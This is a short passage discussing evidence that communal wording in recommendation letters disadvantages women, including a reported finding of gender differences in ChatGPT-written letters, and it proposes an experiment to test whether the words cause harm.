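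There is some evidence that the listed words matter to employers when they appear in recommendation letters. Gaucher and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Madera, Hebl and Martin, in which letters for university psychology posts described women as more communal than men, and candidates with more communal letters were less likely to get the job. This makes the gender differences that Wan and colleagues found in ChatGPT's letters more worrying. But people may also write more about kindness when a candidate has few achievements. A researcher could test whether the words themselves do harm by showing employers letters for equally qualified candidates, with only the communal words changed.
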